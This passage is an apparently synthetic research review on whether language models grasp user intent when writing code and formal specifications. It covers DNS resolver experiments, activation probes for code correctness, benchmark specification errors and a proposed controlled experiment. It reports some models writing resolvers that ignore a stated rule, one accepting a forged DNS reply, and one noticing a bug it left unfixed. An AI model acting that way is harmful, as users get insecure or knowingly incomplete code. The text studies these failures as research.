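The researchers then added one paragraph to the specification that required the defence. The attack had succeeded against all 42 earlier programs, but it succeeded against 13 of the 38 new ones (34%). A second attack, which tested a rule already in the specification, succeeded 24% of the time both before and after the change.

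A human programmer might also assume that a detailed security specification was complete, so the missing defence is not clear evidence that the models ignored what the user wanted. The second attack is a better test. The relevant rule limits how long a resolver may store an answer. When the models played a resolver in conversation, 14 of 15 applied the limit, but seven of the 14 models that wrote resolvers produced at least one that ignored it. The opposite also happened with Claude Haiku 4.5. Its program checked a reply's identification number correctly, but in conversation the model accepted a forged reply whose number didn't match the one it had just listed.

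### Reading correctness from a model's activations

Some researchers look for signs that code is correct in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a program. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues (2025) compared four open models' activations for correct and incorrect solutions to the same tasks, looking for a direction (a weighted combination of the activations) that separates the two groups.

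One task was to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from 0. An incorrect program added those in odd positions instead. CodeLlama 7B assigned this program a higher probability than the correct one, and asking how confident it was didn't reveal the error either. But the score based on its activations ranked the correct program higher.

A follow-up study tested how robust this signal is. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, got the best results from a simple method. If *h* is the list of activations for a program, the direction *v* and the program's score are

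v = mean of h for correct programs − mean of h for incorrect programs

score = (h · v) / |v|

If the two means were (3, 1) and (1, 1), for example, *v* would be (2, 0), and a program with activations (2.5, 4) would score 2.5. The researchers used such scores to pick the correct program out of four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time:

| Programs used to find the direction | Success on BigCodeBench | Success on HumanEval |
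|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions and models' failed attempts, same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| The same kind of pairs, from another benchmark | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Correct solutions and copies with one planted fault, same benchmark | 19.6% | 47.6% |

The direction based on planted faults separated new pairs of the same kind 83% of the time on BigCodeBench, but did worse than guessing at choosing among independent attempts. So the direction did not track correctness in general. All four models were small by current standards (7 to 8 billion parameters), and larger ones may differ.

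A model's activations can also predict whether it will solve a problem before it writes any code. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, recorded a small Qwen model's activations at the end of the prompt for 444 problems. A simple classifier using these activations ranked a problem the model would solve above one it would fail about 88% of the time. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length, the figure was 84%, compared with 66% for length alone. However, the problems ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco did not control for difficulty, so the activations may encode how hard a problem looks.

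The main uncertainty about the model's grasp of intent is whether these signals depend on the request at all. A score might respond to typical signs of faulty code, whatever the user asked for. One simple check is to take the program that adds numbers in odd positions and change the request to ask for odd positions. The same program is then correct, so a score that measures how well code fits the request should rise.

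### Intent, convention or copying?

The strongest argument that models represent intent is that they can infer conditions stated in neither the request nor the code. For the geometry bug in Apache Commons Math, GPT-4 derived an equation about dot products from the word "reversed", and the equation exposed a fault in the code it had seen. Rewording the comment would not have produced that equation, and copying the code's behaviour would have hidden the fault. GPT-4 may have seen the corrected library in training, but recall is unlikely to explain the results on SWE-Clar, because its tasks come from private conversations between clients and freelancers. GPT-6 Astra explained 404 of the 512 requirements in SWE-Clar fully and correctly. It had helped to build the benchmark, but Claude Opus 5, which had not, explained 389.

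A correct explanation could be a paraphrase, because the simulated client's answers contained many of the requirements. Familiarity mattered in work by Konstantinou and colleagues, where GPT-4o-mini judged assertions less accurately after they replaced the meaningful names in the tests. The dot product example relies on a standard fact about reversed vectors, which a model can know without any idea of what a particular user wants. Models also often copy the behaviour of faulty code when it is included in the prompt.

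Those who think models represent intent can answer that people rely on names too, and that describing the code is a reasonable response to being asked to annotate it. People also misread requests. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, half of the programmers asked to work out the smallest missing number got it wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found 80 flawed specifications among the CLEVER benchmark's reference answers, and attributed 21 errors to a wrong interpretation of the description. Claude assigned the causes, so the counts are approximate.

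Neither study provides a proper human baseline. That would require programmers and models to write specifications from the same requests, with the same chance to ask questions, and the people who made the requests to judge the results. Without such a comparison, a model's error rate doesn't show whether it understands requests better or worse than a human colleague would.

Much of the disagreement depends on whose intent we mean. A model can represent what people usually want from a function but not what a particular user wants. For example, models often supply conventional rules, such as that a withdrawal shouldn't make a balance negative, but a user who wants "remove duplicates" to return [1, 3, 4] departs from the convention. The experiments give much stronger evidence that models grasp conventions than that they grasp individual wishes. People also rely on conventions, but a good colleague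 notices when one may not apply and asks.

*CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) covers detecting mismatches between code and commit messages, and *CCISolver* (2025) covers detecting them between code and comments. This is a narrower skill than understanding what the user intended, because a model can notice that a comment and a function disagree without knowing which one the user wants to keep.

### Why a bad specification doesn't prove misunderstanding

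A model can interpret a request correctly and still express it badly in a specification. Misuse of the specification language caused 54% of the unsound conditions that Zhang and Zhai examined, though some of these errors do concern meaning. More than half of those in Java misused the operator that refers to a value before the method ran, which Zhang and Zhai interpret as poor understanding of the boundary between "before" and "after". But a model that misuses this operator may still have interpreted the user's request correctly.

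The reference answers in CLEVER have the same problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* traced 48 of the 80 flawed specifications to pitfalls of the Lean language. The most common was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list is empty, the result is −1" becomes "the list is empty and the result is −1", which rejects every non-empty list.

Of the 270 failures by three leading models in *TLA+-Bench* (2026), 64% occurred because the specification used different names from those in the test's fixed configuration. Another 23% had syntax errors. A name mismatch stops the test before it can check what the specification means, so these failures are no evidence of whether the model understood the description. *TLA+-Bench* goes too far when it argues that a model which writes a well-formed specification with the wrong names has clearly understood it.

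Nor does a good specification prove understanding: GPT-5.5 took its correct formula for the diamond problem straight from the code.

### A test that varies the request and the code separately

An experiment could show whether a model's specification depends on the request or the program by changing one at a time. Suppose one request is for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions (counting from 0), another is for the sum of those in odd positions, and each has a correct program. A model writes a specification for each of the four combinations of request and program. For the list [5, 2, 3, 7], the specification should accept only 8 (5 + 3) if the request is for even positions, and only 7 if it is for odd positions, whichever program the model is given.

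A model that merely paraphrases the request would also pass, so the experiment needs a third variation that keeps the wording and changes the purpose. "Remove duplicates" might come from someone compiling a mailing list, who wants one copy of each address. It might also come from someone looking for values that occur only once, who wants repeated values dropped. The surrounding conversation would make the purpose clear. The competing explanations then predict different results:

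| Explanation | Same request, different code | Same code, different request | Same wording, different purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents the person's intent | Specification stays the same | Changes | Changes |
| It paraphrases the request | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| It recalls a familiar problem | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| It follows the code | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |

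A test for recall should pair a well-known problem with an unusual variant. The even-positions task is in HumanEval, so a model relying on memory might specify even positions for the variant too.

Two specifications can look different and mean the same, so the researchers should compare which outputs each one accepts for a shared set of inputs. This also avoids using a model as the judge. Models give varying answers to identical prompts, so only the change beyond that ordinary variation should count:

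effect of the code = disagreement when only the code differs − disagreement between repeated attempts with the same input

The effect of the request can be measured the same way. Existing work covers parts of this experiment. Wang and colleagues' benchmark pairs many requests with both correct and faulty programs, but they don't report how specifications differed for the same request. The DNS experiment changed one paragraph of the request, but measured the resulting programs instead of specifications.

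### Having the information and acting on it

DeepSeek-R1's handling of the palindrome bug suggests that a model could represent the intent and still fail this test. Similarly, in one of Haeri and Ghelichi's examples, Claude Opus 4.8 pointed out that its function didn't handle negative numbers but left the function unchanged.

To separate the two, researchers could also ask the model in a new conversation what the program should return for a few small inputs. They could then request the specification twice, with and without an explicit instruction to describe the intended behaviour. If the model gives the right outputs but writes the right specification only with the instruction, it has the information but doesn't use it by default. If the outputs are wrong as well, the model more likely lacks the information, though an arithmetic slip could also cause wrong outputs.

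Finding a signal in a model's activations doesn't show whether the model uses it. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues studied six diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text, in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026). Simple classifiers could distinguish passing from failing attempts using the models' activations. Pushing the activations in the "correct" direction did not reliably improve the code, while pushing them the other way made it worse. This asymmetry is hard to interpret because almost any large disturbance might damage the output.

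For a more specific intervention using the paired requests, researchers could give the model the even-positions request but replace some of its activations with those recorded for the odd-positions request. If the model then wrote a correct specification for odd positions, this would show that those activations carry the difference between the two requests and that the model uses them.
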